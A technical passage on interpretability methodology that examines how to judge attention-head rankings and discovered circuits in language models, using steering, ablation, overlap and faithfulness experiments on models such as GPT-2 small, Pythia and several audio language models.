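Some of this could be a ceiling effect, since the edits had an average success score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They concluded that finding where the model carries a fact in an ordinary run, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where someone can override that fact by editing.

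These experiments edited MLP weights, so they do not measure how well a head ranking predicts the effect of steering. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested attention heads directly by repeating the ITI experiment on Alpaca-7B. It selected the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads whose outputs best distinguished truthful from untruthful answers. Steering these heads worked much better than steering 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

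Wang and Veitch then replaced the ITI vectors with trained ones. For each set of heads, they used gradient descent to learn what to add and how strongly to add it on each input, to make truthful answers more likely. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as a trained edit to all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets, including ones that had failed with ITI. They also tested 24 single heads drawn at random. Five worked as well as the edit to all the heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

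The first comparison favoured the selected heads because ITI computes its vectors from the same activations used to train the probes. If a probe cannot separate the two kinds of answer in a head's output, the difference between their averages is probably mostly noise. The random heads therefore received worse vectors, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of choosing different heads.

Successful steering experiments can still be informative even though trained edits succeed at random locations, because training can add something new to a head. A fixed attention bias isn't trained and has far fewer ways to succeed. The success at random locations shows that an advantage over random heads can come from how the edit is made. The selected heads may still be special, since they kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores even with trained edits.

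Other researchers have since found that the heads where a property can be read are often poor places to change it. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that steering the heads that best reveal whether an answer is correct lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 40.8% to 23.6%. One explanation, from *LocUS* (2026), is that many heads contain a detectable trace of a property, but only a few write it strongly. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering heads that strongly separate correct from incorrect reasoning had no consistent advantage over steering random heads.

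*COMPASS* addresses this problem by selecting heads according to how far they shift the next token's logits, which consistently improved accuracy in three models. This makes sense if the goal is better answers, but it is partly circular as validation, because it chooses heads for nearly the same property that the steering test measures.

### Steering audio models to one speaker

Das used an attention bias to test heads in three audio language models. Each recording lasts 33.5 seconds and contains six people reading in turn, and the model has to describe what one of them talks about. Without steering, the models described the right speaker in 6% to 16% of trials, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. A program tried to match each description to a speaker's transcript and counted the trial as a failure if it found no match.

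To choose heads, Das asked about each speaker in turn and recorded how much attention every head placed on each speaker's segment. Let *A* be the attention on segment *j* when the question is about speaker *i*. Two scores use the same measurements:

$$\text{mass}(h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i} A_{ii}, \qquad \text{selectivity}(h) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i} \frac{A_{ii}}{\sum_j A_{ij}}$$

Attention mass, described earlier, is measured here for the speaker the question asks about. Selectivity is that speaker's share of the head's attention to all six speakers. Suppose one head always places 0.10 on every speaker, while another places 0.05 on the speaker the question asks about and 0.002 on each of the others. The first head has the higher mass, but its selectivity is only 0.17, compared with 0.83 for the second.

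Das steered the top 100 heads from each ranking, less than a tenth of the heads in each model, and ran 300 trials per ranking on new recordings:

| Model | Heads in both top-100 lists | Success with selectivity heads | Success with attention-mass heads | Success with random heads (two draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% | 6.0%, 15.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% | 17.0%, 18.7% |
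| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% | 45.3%, 52.7% |

In Ultravox, two reasonable ways to summarise the same attention weights selected almost completely different heads, and only one set of heads could steer the model. This does not show that attention mass is a bad score in general. Das also tested vision-language models, and attention mass beat a random draw in five of six settings overall, though only barely in one of them. Selectivity did clearly better than mass in four of the six.

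Depth might explain the failure in Ultravox. The attention-mass heads were in layer 6 on average and the selectivity heads in layer 23. Das compared both lists only with random heads from the later layers, so any hundred heads around layer 6 might fail. When Das weighted the attention by the size of each head's output vectors, the mass ranking improved a little, with its success rate rising from 1.7% to at most 20.3%.

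Das also selected heads without using any audio. For each audio model, Das took the text-only model it was built from, or a close relative, and ranked that model's heads on a written version of the task. Das then steered the heads with the same numbers in the audio model. Steering succeeded in 95.0% of trials for Qwen2-Audio, 85.0% for Ultravox and 80.8% for SALMONN. The selectivity ranking therefore reflects something more general than a quirk of the recordings.

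#### Which of the hundred heads matter

To find out whether the heads shared by the audio and text lists were the important ones, Das steered them alone and compared them with equally large random subsets of the original hundred:

| Model | Shared heads | Success with shared heads | Success with random subsets of the hundred (mean of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 66 | 97.5% | 93.6% |
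| Ultravox | 71 | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| SALMONN | 74 | 77.5% | 86.4% |

The random subsets did nearly as well as the shared heads in two models and better in the third. The comparison could not distinguish the two very well, because about 70% of the heads in each random subset were also shared. Das concludes that about two thirds of the list is enough to steer the models, but does not conclude that the heads work because they are shared.

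Successful steering with a whole list is limited evidence about the individual heads in it. If removing a random third of the heads makes little difference, up to a third of them could be irrelevant and the list would still steer well. But success falls when too many heads are removed. In Ultravox, keeping only the top 50 heads lowered it from 98.3% to 69.2%, and keeping the top 25 lowered it to 28.3%. Testing several list sizes, with random subsets of the list at each size, gives a rough idea of how many heads the result depends on.

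### Choosing the strength

A single strength can hide how an edit works. Take an invented head that places 0.05 of its attention on the target passage, 0.15 on the competing passages and 0.80 on everything else:

| Strength *B* | Target | Competing passages | Everything else | Share of the target's gain that comes from competing passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | – |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 51% |
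| 5 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 18% |

The target can gain at most 0.15 from the competing passages. Any further gain has to come from the rest of the prompt.

Das measured the same shift in Ultravox. Steering succeeded in 98.7% of trials at *B* = 5 and 99.0% at *B* = 10,000, so it had already levelled off at *B* = 5. At *B* = 2, 82% of the attention that the target speaker gained came from the other speakers, as expected of an edit that redirects attention between speakers. At *B* = 5, only 17% came from the other speakers, while 42% came from the text of the prompt and 41% from the attention sink, an early token to which heads assign unused attention. At *B* = 10,000, only 7% came from the other speakers.

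The edit also disturbed the heads' other behavior. For each head and trial, Das found the smallest group of tokens that normally received 80% of the attention. At *B* = 5, that group lost at least a tenth of its attention in 76% of cases, compared with 55% for random heads in the same layers. High steering success at this strength therefore does not show that the heads normally select between speakers by moving attention from one to another, but it is still evidence that the ranking found relevant heads, since Das computed the ranking before making any edit.

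Extreme settings raise another concern, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. An internal state that no ordinary input produces may activate dormant pathways and so change the output through a route the model does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the concern is narrower than this. Das takes no side, and describes the steering results as evidence of what the model can do through these heads, not necessarily what it does without steering.

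An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by choosing a steering strength that keeps attention within the range the model could reach without intervention. For an attention bias, the evaluator records how much attention each head gives a passage when the prompt contains a question about it. If the invented head never places more than 0.40 of its attention on such a passage, *B* should not exceed about 2.4, because a larger bias would push its attention above that level. A weak effect at this strength does not prove that the head is unimportant, as the EuroLLM experiment described earlier illustrates.

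For an added vector, β is the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations of the head's ordinary output. A shift of 2 is unusual but plausible, while a shift of 20 is almost certainly outside the normal range.

It is best to plot the effect at several steering strengths, including some within the range that ordinarily occurs in the unmodified model. If success rises gradually and is already well above the control within that range, the heads plausibly have this influence in the unmodified model. If the effect appears only far beyond that range, the experiment supports only the claim that steering these heads can force the output.

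The effect of steering the random heads should also be measured across a range of strengths. Comparing the two sets at a strength tuned for the selected heads is unfair, because that strength may be too weak or too strong for the random heads. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* chooses the strengths for selected and random heads separately on validation data. It also reverses the steering direction. A direction that represents correct reasoning should help with one sign and harm with the other, but neither sign was consistently better.

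### Random heads and leftover heads

In Ultravox, ten random draws that matched the selected heads layer by layer had success rates from 0.7% to 66.3%, with a mean of 25.0%. The first two random draws had rates of 45.3% and 52.7%, which on their own might suggest that random heads in this model steer about half the time.

Smaller sets can vary just as much. Das drew five random sets of 29 heads as controls for the part of the Ultravox list that was not shared with the text model:

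| Set of 29 heads in Ultravox | Steering success |
|---|---|
| Heads from the list | 38.3% |
| Random draw 1 | 65.0% |
| Random draw 2 | 0.8% |
| Random draw 3 | 15.8% |
| Random draw 4 | 32.5% |
| Random draw 5 | 38.3% |

The heads from the list would look very effective if the second draw were the only control, but worse than random if the first were. The five draws span 64.2 percentage points, whereas five draws of 34 heads in Qwen2-Audio spanned 2.5. Das could not explain the difference, so an evaluator cannot know in advance how much the controls will vary in a new model.

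As with ablation, testing more prompts does not solve this problem. Each set in the table had 120 trials, which gives a standard error of roughly four percentage points for a success rate near 30%, but the standard deviation between the five draws is 24 points. Das therefore does not report confidence intervals based on resampled prompts for comparisons with random heads.

The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If the selected heads were no better than random, the chance that they would beat all *n* random sets is

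$$p = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This is 25% with three draws, 9% with ten and 5% with 19. The 99.0% success rate for the full Ultravox list is more than three standard deviations above the mean of its ten matched draws, so the main result does not depend on which draw one uses. Conclusions based on differences of ten or 20 points could depend on the draw.

Another control is to steer the heads that the method left out. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, from July 2026, uses this control on prompts where the system and user messages conflict, for example by asking for answers in different languages. Its intervention, a variant of attention steering, multiplies a head's value vectors by 3.5 at the system instruction's tokens and by 0.25 at the user instruction's. This changes how much each instruction contributes without changing the attention weights. For each prompt, direct logit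 attribution selects the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the model's first token than the system's does.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged here over four versions of the task. Repetitive output means that the model repeated the same five-token sequence more than twice:

| Heads steered | Followed the system message | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – |
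| Selected heads | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half of all heads | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| All except the selected heads | 9.8% | 0.38% |

Steering a random half of the heads achieved 72% of the improvement from steering the selected ones, probably because a random half contains about half of the selected heads. Steering only unselected heads had almost no effect, which suggests that the selection does matter. To avoid overlap between the random and selected heads, Das drew most random controls from outside the selected list.

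However, the failure of the leftover heads follows partly from how the rule selects heads. The rule measures contributions to the token that the model was about to produce, which in a failed case usually follows the user's instruction. In many leftover heads, the system's instruction contributes to that token at least as much as the user's does, so boosting the system's instruction there can make the wrong token more likely. The experiment shows that the rule picks heads where this edit works, but a different edit might work in some of the leftover heads.

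### What counts as success

A steering score usually counts the share of trials with the intended output. The remaining trials can contain different kinds of failure, as Das's results for Ultravox show:

| Heads steered | Right speaker | Wrong speaker | No identifiable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| Top 100 by selectivity | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Top 100 by attention mass | 1.7% | 28.6% | 69.7% |

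Steering the attention-mass heads made most descriptions impossible to match to any speaker, but it did not make the model describe the wrong speaker more often. If the model had described the wrong speaker in 98% of trials, the success rate would have been about the same, but that result would have meant that the heads could redirect the description and that the steering had pushed it in the wrong direction.

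Unusable output can also raise a score. One of the instruction tests counts a hijacking attempt as failed if the model does not do what the attacker asked. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* found that, at very high steering strengths, some attempts failed only because the model no longer produced coherent text. Counting unusable output separately at every strength reveals both problems.

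#### Symbols and meanings

Steering can also produce the intended answer without changing the judgement it was meant to change. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026), Gao, Peng and colleagues tested vectors meant to change a model's judgement of whether some behaviour was taboo, normal or expected. They computed the vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that favours "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for it, while a vector that only promotes the letter C will still promote C.

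In their main experiment, they added vectors to the residual stream of four models. With the original letters, steering moved the preference toward the intended answer by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the preference still moved 3.00 toward the original letter, but 0.33 away from the intended meaning. The letter had a larger effect than the meaning under all five reassignments.

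Gao and colleagues repeated the test with an ITI-style method that adds vectors to selected heads. In the three models where this method worked with the original letters, the letter again had the larger effect under all five reassignments. On average, the effect on the intended meaning was positive in only two of the five.

This does not happen with every task or model, so the pattern has to be measured for each case. When they steered the residual stream on a different set of social judgements, the preference followed the meaning under all five reassignments. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning and the other three models followed the letters.

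Reassigning the letters does not show what the model will do when it writes freely. Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors for Llama-2 on multiple-choice and open questions. A refusal vector strongly increased the model's preference for the refusing option but did not make it refuse more in written answers. A sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made written answers more sycophantic.

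The same confusion could arise with IOI. If an experimenter computes a vector from prompts where the answer is always "Mary", adding it might just promote that name. Testing the vector on prompts with other names, and on prompts where "Mary" is the repeated name, would show whether its effect depends on the word itself or on the word's role in the sentence.

#### Effects on other tasks

Steering that achieves its target may still harm the model's performance on other tasks. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* measures this with a simplified version that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.1% to 57.6%, and scores on two other general tests fell by about two points each. With much weaker suppression of the user message, MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the model still followed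 the system message in 60.6% of conflicts, up from 6.8%.

Some of this loss is unsurprising, since the user message contains the question the model has to answer. A more specific test uses prompts where the two messages agree and steering should change nothing. On these prompts, the average score fell by 2.0 points, from 55.6 to 53.6, but scores on the two safety tasks fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points.

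Steering a few heads may do less harm than changing a whole layer. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that changing a model's style through a small set of heads causes much less degradation than changing it through the residual stream. In *LocUS*, a variant that spread the edit over all heads lost accuracy on MMLU. Having few side effects makes a set of heads more useful for control, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a harmless edit can still work through a route the model does not normally use.

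For IOI, the off-target tests could include both prompts with no repeated name and ordinary text where the next word is not a name. If steering the name-mover heads toward "John" also makes "John" more likely after "The capital of France is", the steering is promoting the name regardless of context.

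## When overlap and intervention effects disagree

A method can recover most of a labelled circuit, yet the components it finds may be unable to do the task. Hanna and colleagues found such cases in GPT-2 small in an early systematic comparison, and concluded that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. Later work raises problems for both measures, because quite different circuits can pass the same test and a faithfulness score can favour the worse of two circuits.

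### High overlap with low faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues scored every edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks, using activation patching, edge attribution patching, and attribution patching with integrated gradients. From each set of scores they built circuits of increasing size, usually 30 to 1,000 edges. They started at the logits and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that fed into a component already in the circuit. They then set all other edges to their values on corrupted prompts and calculated normalised faithfulness, which is 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the full model.

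Both gradient methods overlapped well with the published circuits. On IOI their precision and recall for edges were similar, and on greater-than the integrated-gradients version was somewhat better. Their faithfulness differed much more on some tasks:

| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| IOI | Both gradient methods level off near 0.6, while activation patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Both exceed 0.8, but trail activation patching up to 500 edges |
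| Greater-than | Integrated gradients lead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a given capital | Integrated gradients lead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | Ordinary attribution patching stays at zero until 1,000 edges |
| Category of a given word | At 2,000 edges, integrated gradients with KL divergence reach 1, and ordinary attribution patching is about halfway |

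The failure on subject–verb agreement occurred because ordinary attribution patching gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which the model needs for almost everything. At around 250 edges, the attribution patching circuit was far less faithful than the integrated-gradients circuit, even though it overlapped more with the activation patching circuit. Leaving out one edge in 250 changes the overlap by less than half a percentage point.

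Hanna and colleagues also looked for the smallest attribution patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, meaning it did no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. The full model's logit difference was 0.03 on those prompts and 3.80 on ordinary ones. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task was 51% faithful.

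This result shows that a recall of 0.9 is not evidence that the selected components are enough for the task. The labelled heads may still be correct, because the circuit can fail the faithfulness test for other reasons. A head counts as found even if the circuit includes only a few of its edges, and the test then corrupts all its other edges. The circuit can also lack an essential MLP without lowering recall, since the published IOI circuit contains no MLPs. A test that keeps each head's whole output would be less demanding.

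#### Overlap between tasks

Researchers also use overlap to judge whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues tested this by adding three tasks, two variants of greater-than and one that involves naming the capital of a given country. For each of the nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85% and ran it on the other eight. If the model uses the same mechanism for two tasks, each task's circuit should work on the other task.

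Across all pairs of tasks, cross-task faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. In a linear fit, node overlap explained 74% of the variance, and adding edge overlap did not improve this. Much of the fit comes from pairs at the extremes, since circuits that share almost nothing rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits usually do.

Moderate overlap between two tasks' circuits poorly predicted whether each circuit would work on the other task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 for nodes. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two greater-than variants had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

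The overlap score is symmetric, so it cannot represent a difference between the two directions. Replacing it with recall, which can differ by direction, helped only partly. Recall showed that the large category circuit covers many of the smaller ones, but it overestimated that circuit's similarity to the greater-than circuits. The baseline overlap also depends on circuit size. Two random sets that each contain 40% of a model's nodes have an expected overlap of about 0.25, which was roughly the lowest node overlap between any two tasks.

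Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with manual labels would measure a circuit's completeness, rather than its faithfulness, if researchers could trust the labels to be complete. They add that a completeness measure should ideally work without labels, since the labels may be unreliable. They also propose weighting each edge by its importance when comparing circuits, which would require published circuits to include edge scores.

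### Several sets can pass the same test

An intervention test has a pass mark, such as restoring 90% of the answers. More than one set of heads can reach it, even without backup heads or any other interaction. Suppose four heads, A, B, C and D, independently add 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0 to the logit difference. The smallest sets that pass depend on the mark:

| Logit difference required | Smallest sets that pass |
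|---|---|
| 3.0 | AB, AC, AD, BC |
| 3.5 | AB, AC |
| 4.0 | ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD |
| 5.0 | ABC |

If a researcher found AB first and labelled it the circuit, a method that returned BC would score 0.5 on both precision and recall, even though BC passes the same test at 3.0. Raising the threshold to 3.5 would make BC fail, but AC would still pass.

#### Three heads that switch the answer

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest sufficient sets in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture. Those five differed from one another only in random seed. All six models preferred the right name on at least 98.9% of IOI prompts.

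The test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. In one, John gives Mary a drink, and in the other, Mary gives John a drink. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but, at the last token position only, replaces the selected heads' outputs with their outputs from the second prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then ranks the second prompt's answer above the first's.

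For each model, He and colleagues took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested every single head and every pair among all 144 heads. The table gives the highest success rate for each number of heads:

| Heads swapped | GPT-2 small | Five seed models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 29.0% to 47.7% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 90.5% to 97.5% |
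| 3 | 90.5% | 99.0% to 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% to 100% |

At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small therefore needs three heads and each seed model needs two. The three heads are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which are three of the four S-inhibition heads. All three are in the reference set, so their overlap scores against the 26 labels are

$$P = \frac{3}{3} = 1.0, \qquad R = \frac{3}{26} = 0.12, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{3+26} = 0.21$$

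Three heads can match at most 3 of the 26 labels, so the low recall does not mean that the search did badly. The test also does not show that the other 23 labels are wrong, because the three heads can switch the answer only if the name movers still work and respond to the new signal. With every other head ablated, these three could not copy a name to the output. "Sufficient" in this experiment means sufficient to change which name the rest of the model selects.

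The choice of token position also limits recall. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads act earlier in the prompt, and a swap at the last position cannot change anything at an earlier one. If the method selects heads only for their labelled roles, it therefore cannot select these nine of the 26 labelled heads, and recall can be at most 17/26, or 0.65.

The 14 candidates for GPT-2 small are 11 labelled heads and three unlabelled ones. Name mover 9.6 is missing from the candidates, which fits its low rank in other causal comparisons. The negative name movers are also missing, as expected, because the ranking favours heads that push toward the new answer.

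#### How stable the smallest set is

The result also depends on the threshold. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four of its 14 candidate heads, while three of the seed models still need two heads and the other two models need three. At 90%, the three S-inhibition heads pass narrowly, succeeding on about 1,853 of the 2,048 pairs, roughly ten more than they needed.

Such a narrow result could easily reverse on new prompts. He and colleagues developed a sequential test that keeps sampling prompt pairs until the evidence for a claim is strong enough, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. The test needed a median of 93,916 interventions to establish that some set of three heads passes in GPT-2 small, but only 391 for the seed model whose best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time. The number of interventions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold.

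Researchers more often test every candidate set on one batch of prompts and report the best. With hundreds of candidates, one is likely to do better on that batch than it would on other prompts. He et al. found that this procedure accepts a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000 when the best set is really half a percentage point below the threshold.

The smallest set of heads can change during training even when the model's accuracy hardly does. In one seed model, the success rate of the best pair was 95.8% after 200,000 training steps, between 93.7% and 94.4% at the next three checkpoints, and 96.3% at the end. At a 95% threshold, the smallest set therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

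Labels from one model also cannot serve as a reference set for another, because head numbers have no shared meaning across separately trained models. The five pairs in the seed models contain ten heads, and five of those happen to have the same numbers as labelled heads in GPT-2 small, so scoring them against the GPT-2 small list would give a precision of 0.5. About three matches would be expected from the layers alone.

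In these experiments, only one set of the smallest passing size met the 90% threshold among each model's candidates. But larger sets also passed, so a method that returned the best four heads in GPT-2 small would meet the same threshold with a different list of heads.

### When different circuits share one mechanism

Stronger evidence of rival explanations comes from networks small enough to search completely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes experiments by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions and enumerated the valid explanations of each network. They found several circuits that reproduced the network without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests for the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

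Méloux and colleagues describe a problem of identifiability, in which the tests do not determine a unique explanation. An intervention test may therefore not be enough to choose between two lists of attention heads, because both could pass. A ranking that disagrees with a labelled list is also not necessarily wrong, although results from tiny networks do not establish how often this happens in a language model.

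*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Each prompt consists of five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and the first five tokens again, and the model should then predict the target. Four conditions each draw tokens from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a fifth is a mixed control. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each condition in each model, using a different sample of tokens each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

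The circuits from different frequency bands looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average edge overlap of 0.366. But two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of *J* corresponds to a shared proportion of

$$s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

If an evaluator used one ACDC circuit as the reference set for another from the same band, precision and recall would be only about 0.56, even though both circuits came from the same task and model. In the smallest model, where the overlap was 0.795, they would be about 0.89.

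Several experiments tested whether the differences between bands matter. The researchers first separated edges that appeared in all five conditions from those that appeared in only one. When they added one band's specific edges to the shared core, accuracy rose on every band. The average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where ACDC found the edges. Edges found only for rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones. The band-specific edges were also unstable. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs, compared with 57% to 82% of shared-core edges.

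The core of edges shared by every frequency band recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, and less in larger models. Adding edges that appeared in most bands raised this to at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. In separate intervention tests, internal representations could also be exchanged between bands. The researchers concluded that the circuits were different samples from a family of subgraphs that carry out the same computation.

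A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak to find a difference. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components in six of the trained models. In those models, the same procedure found differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits. For the copying task, the procedure could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, so smaller specialisations could still exist. It could also miss separate mechanisms at different token positions, because each edge represented a connection across all positions.

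Transfer is a better test of shared mechanism than edge overlap, but circuit size can affect the results. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common tokens, while circuits from common tokens were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this gap mainly to the rare-token circuits being larger and containing more of the other circuits' edges. Without a size comparison, the gap could be mistaken for evidence of different mechanisms.

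The test result also depends on whether one tests whole components or single edges. In the Pythia models, restoring every outgoing edge of the selected components raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. A list of heads can therefore pass the test easily even if the selected edges would fail.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

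So far the intervention test has served as a check on overlap, but *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether faithfulness scores are themselves reliable for choosing the better circuit. It compares pairs of circuits of the same size. The faithfulness score is based on the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's on 100 prompts. The behavioural score is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 held-out prompts that match the full model's or, for the greater-than task, give a valid year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the worse behavioural score.

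The first experiment did not use a discovery method at all. The researchers took published circuits for four tasks and replaced between one component and 75% of the components with others from the model, keeping the size constant. These are the shares of misranked pairs among the altered circuits:

| Task | Resampled values | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
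| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of the pairs, ignoring ties. Faithfulness misranks far fewer under resampling. With zero ablation on the greater-than task, it does no better than chance, and the preferred circuit in a misranked pair lost an average of 25.5 percentage points. The acronym row is the closest to a head ranking because its circuit consists of eight whole heads, while the other three circuits consist of edges.

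The second experiment compared circuits that automated methods had found. The researchers ran each method with 30 seeds per task and compared its circuits only with one another. Averaged over the four tasks, with resampled values, the results were:

| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
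| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The losses behind the 13% to 24% rates are small. With 100 held-out prompts, one or two prompts can account for a loss of one or two points, so some of the reversals may reflect sampling error in the behavioural score. Small differences in KL divergence also need not match differences in answers, since a slight shift in probability can change the top answer when two options are close. However, changing the metric does not solve the problem. Across all three replacements, the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference alike in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of these the loss was at least five points.

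#### Restoring the missing inputs

The proposed cause is that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Two circuits can react differently to these altered inputs, so the score partly measures how well each one works with them. To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment and a parallel one on InterpBench models. To exclude near-ties and chance reversals, they required a loss of at least half a point and the same misranking on both sets of prompts.

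For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals to randomly chosen groups of connections outside the circuits, without changing either circuit. They tried up to 50 choices per pair, each covering 5% to 80% of the groups. They counted a pair as repaired only if the same choice made the score rank the better circuit higher on both the first set of prompts and the held-out ones. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs this way. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, which typically meant the inputs to a single component.

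This is good evidence that the surrounding inputs can decide which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that the restored context is the correct one. The search made many attempts and stopped looking at a level only after ten, so we should compare its success rate with how often similar changes would reverse a correct ranking. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Because they chose the 100 pairs for persistent misranking, the 96% figure does not apply to misranked pairs in general.

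#### What remains if the yardstick is also an intervention

The behavioural score is not independent of the method under test. The researchers measured a circuit's held-out answers by running it with resampled values outside it, so the same change in context also affects the score. When faithfulness is measured with zeros and disagrees with the behavioural score, the disagreement shows that zeros and resampled values rank circuits differently, but it does not by itself show which ranking is right.

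Two findings support judging a circuit by how often its answers agree with the full model's. In the ten InterpBench models, whose designers specified the circuits in advance, those circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 100% of held-out answers. Agreement also generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a circuit. For IOI, it fell from 99.0% for the published circuit to 47.7% after they replaced three quarters of it. Docstring provides weaker support because even its published circuit agreed with the model only 34% of the time.

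The reversals involving known circuits are the most convincing because they do not rely on the yardstick alone. In one InterpBench model, zero ablation ranked the altered circuit above the built-in one in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61.3 points. The altered circuits lacked parts of a mechanism that the designers had built in, so ranking them higher is a mistake by either standard.

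The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the headline rates suggest. A faithfulness score under one type of ablation is a poor basis for choosing between circuits with similar scores, and zero ablation can give a much worse circuit the higher score, even when the scores are far apart. The experiments do not show that circuits with high faithfulness usually have the wrong mechanism. A circuit must match the model's answers to have captured its mechanism, but it could also match them through a different mechanism.

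### Four combinations of overlap and effect

An evaluator with both an overlap score and an intervention result has four possible outcomes. "High" should mean clearly above layer-matched random heads, for both the overlap and the effect:

| Overlap with labels | Effect of intervening | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The method found heads that the behaviour depends on; the labels and the intervention share the same blind spots; many of the heads matter for every task |
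| High | Low | Other heads compensate; helpful and opposing heads cancel out; the selection lacks an essential component; the intervention leaves the heads' relevant signal unchanged; some labels are wrong |
| Low | High | The method found a different sufficient set; it found real heads that the labels omit; the labels come from another model or kind of prompt; the intervention does general damage |
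| Low | Low | The method failed; the cutoff is too small; MLPs or many weak heads carry the behaviour; both the labels and the intervention test something other than what the method measures |

When overlap and intervention effects are both high, the main doubt is whether the two results are independent, because the method, the labels and the ablation may all use the same three-name sentences. Agreement between the two results under a different kind of corruption would be more informative than a higher score under the original one.

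High overlap with a low effect has different explanations depending on the experiment. If removing the heads does little, then most obviously, other components may be compensating for them or the heads' effects may cancel out. If the heads fail to perform the task when everything else is ablated, something essential is more likely missing from the set, as in Hanna and colleagues' unfaithful IOI circuit.

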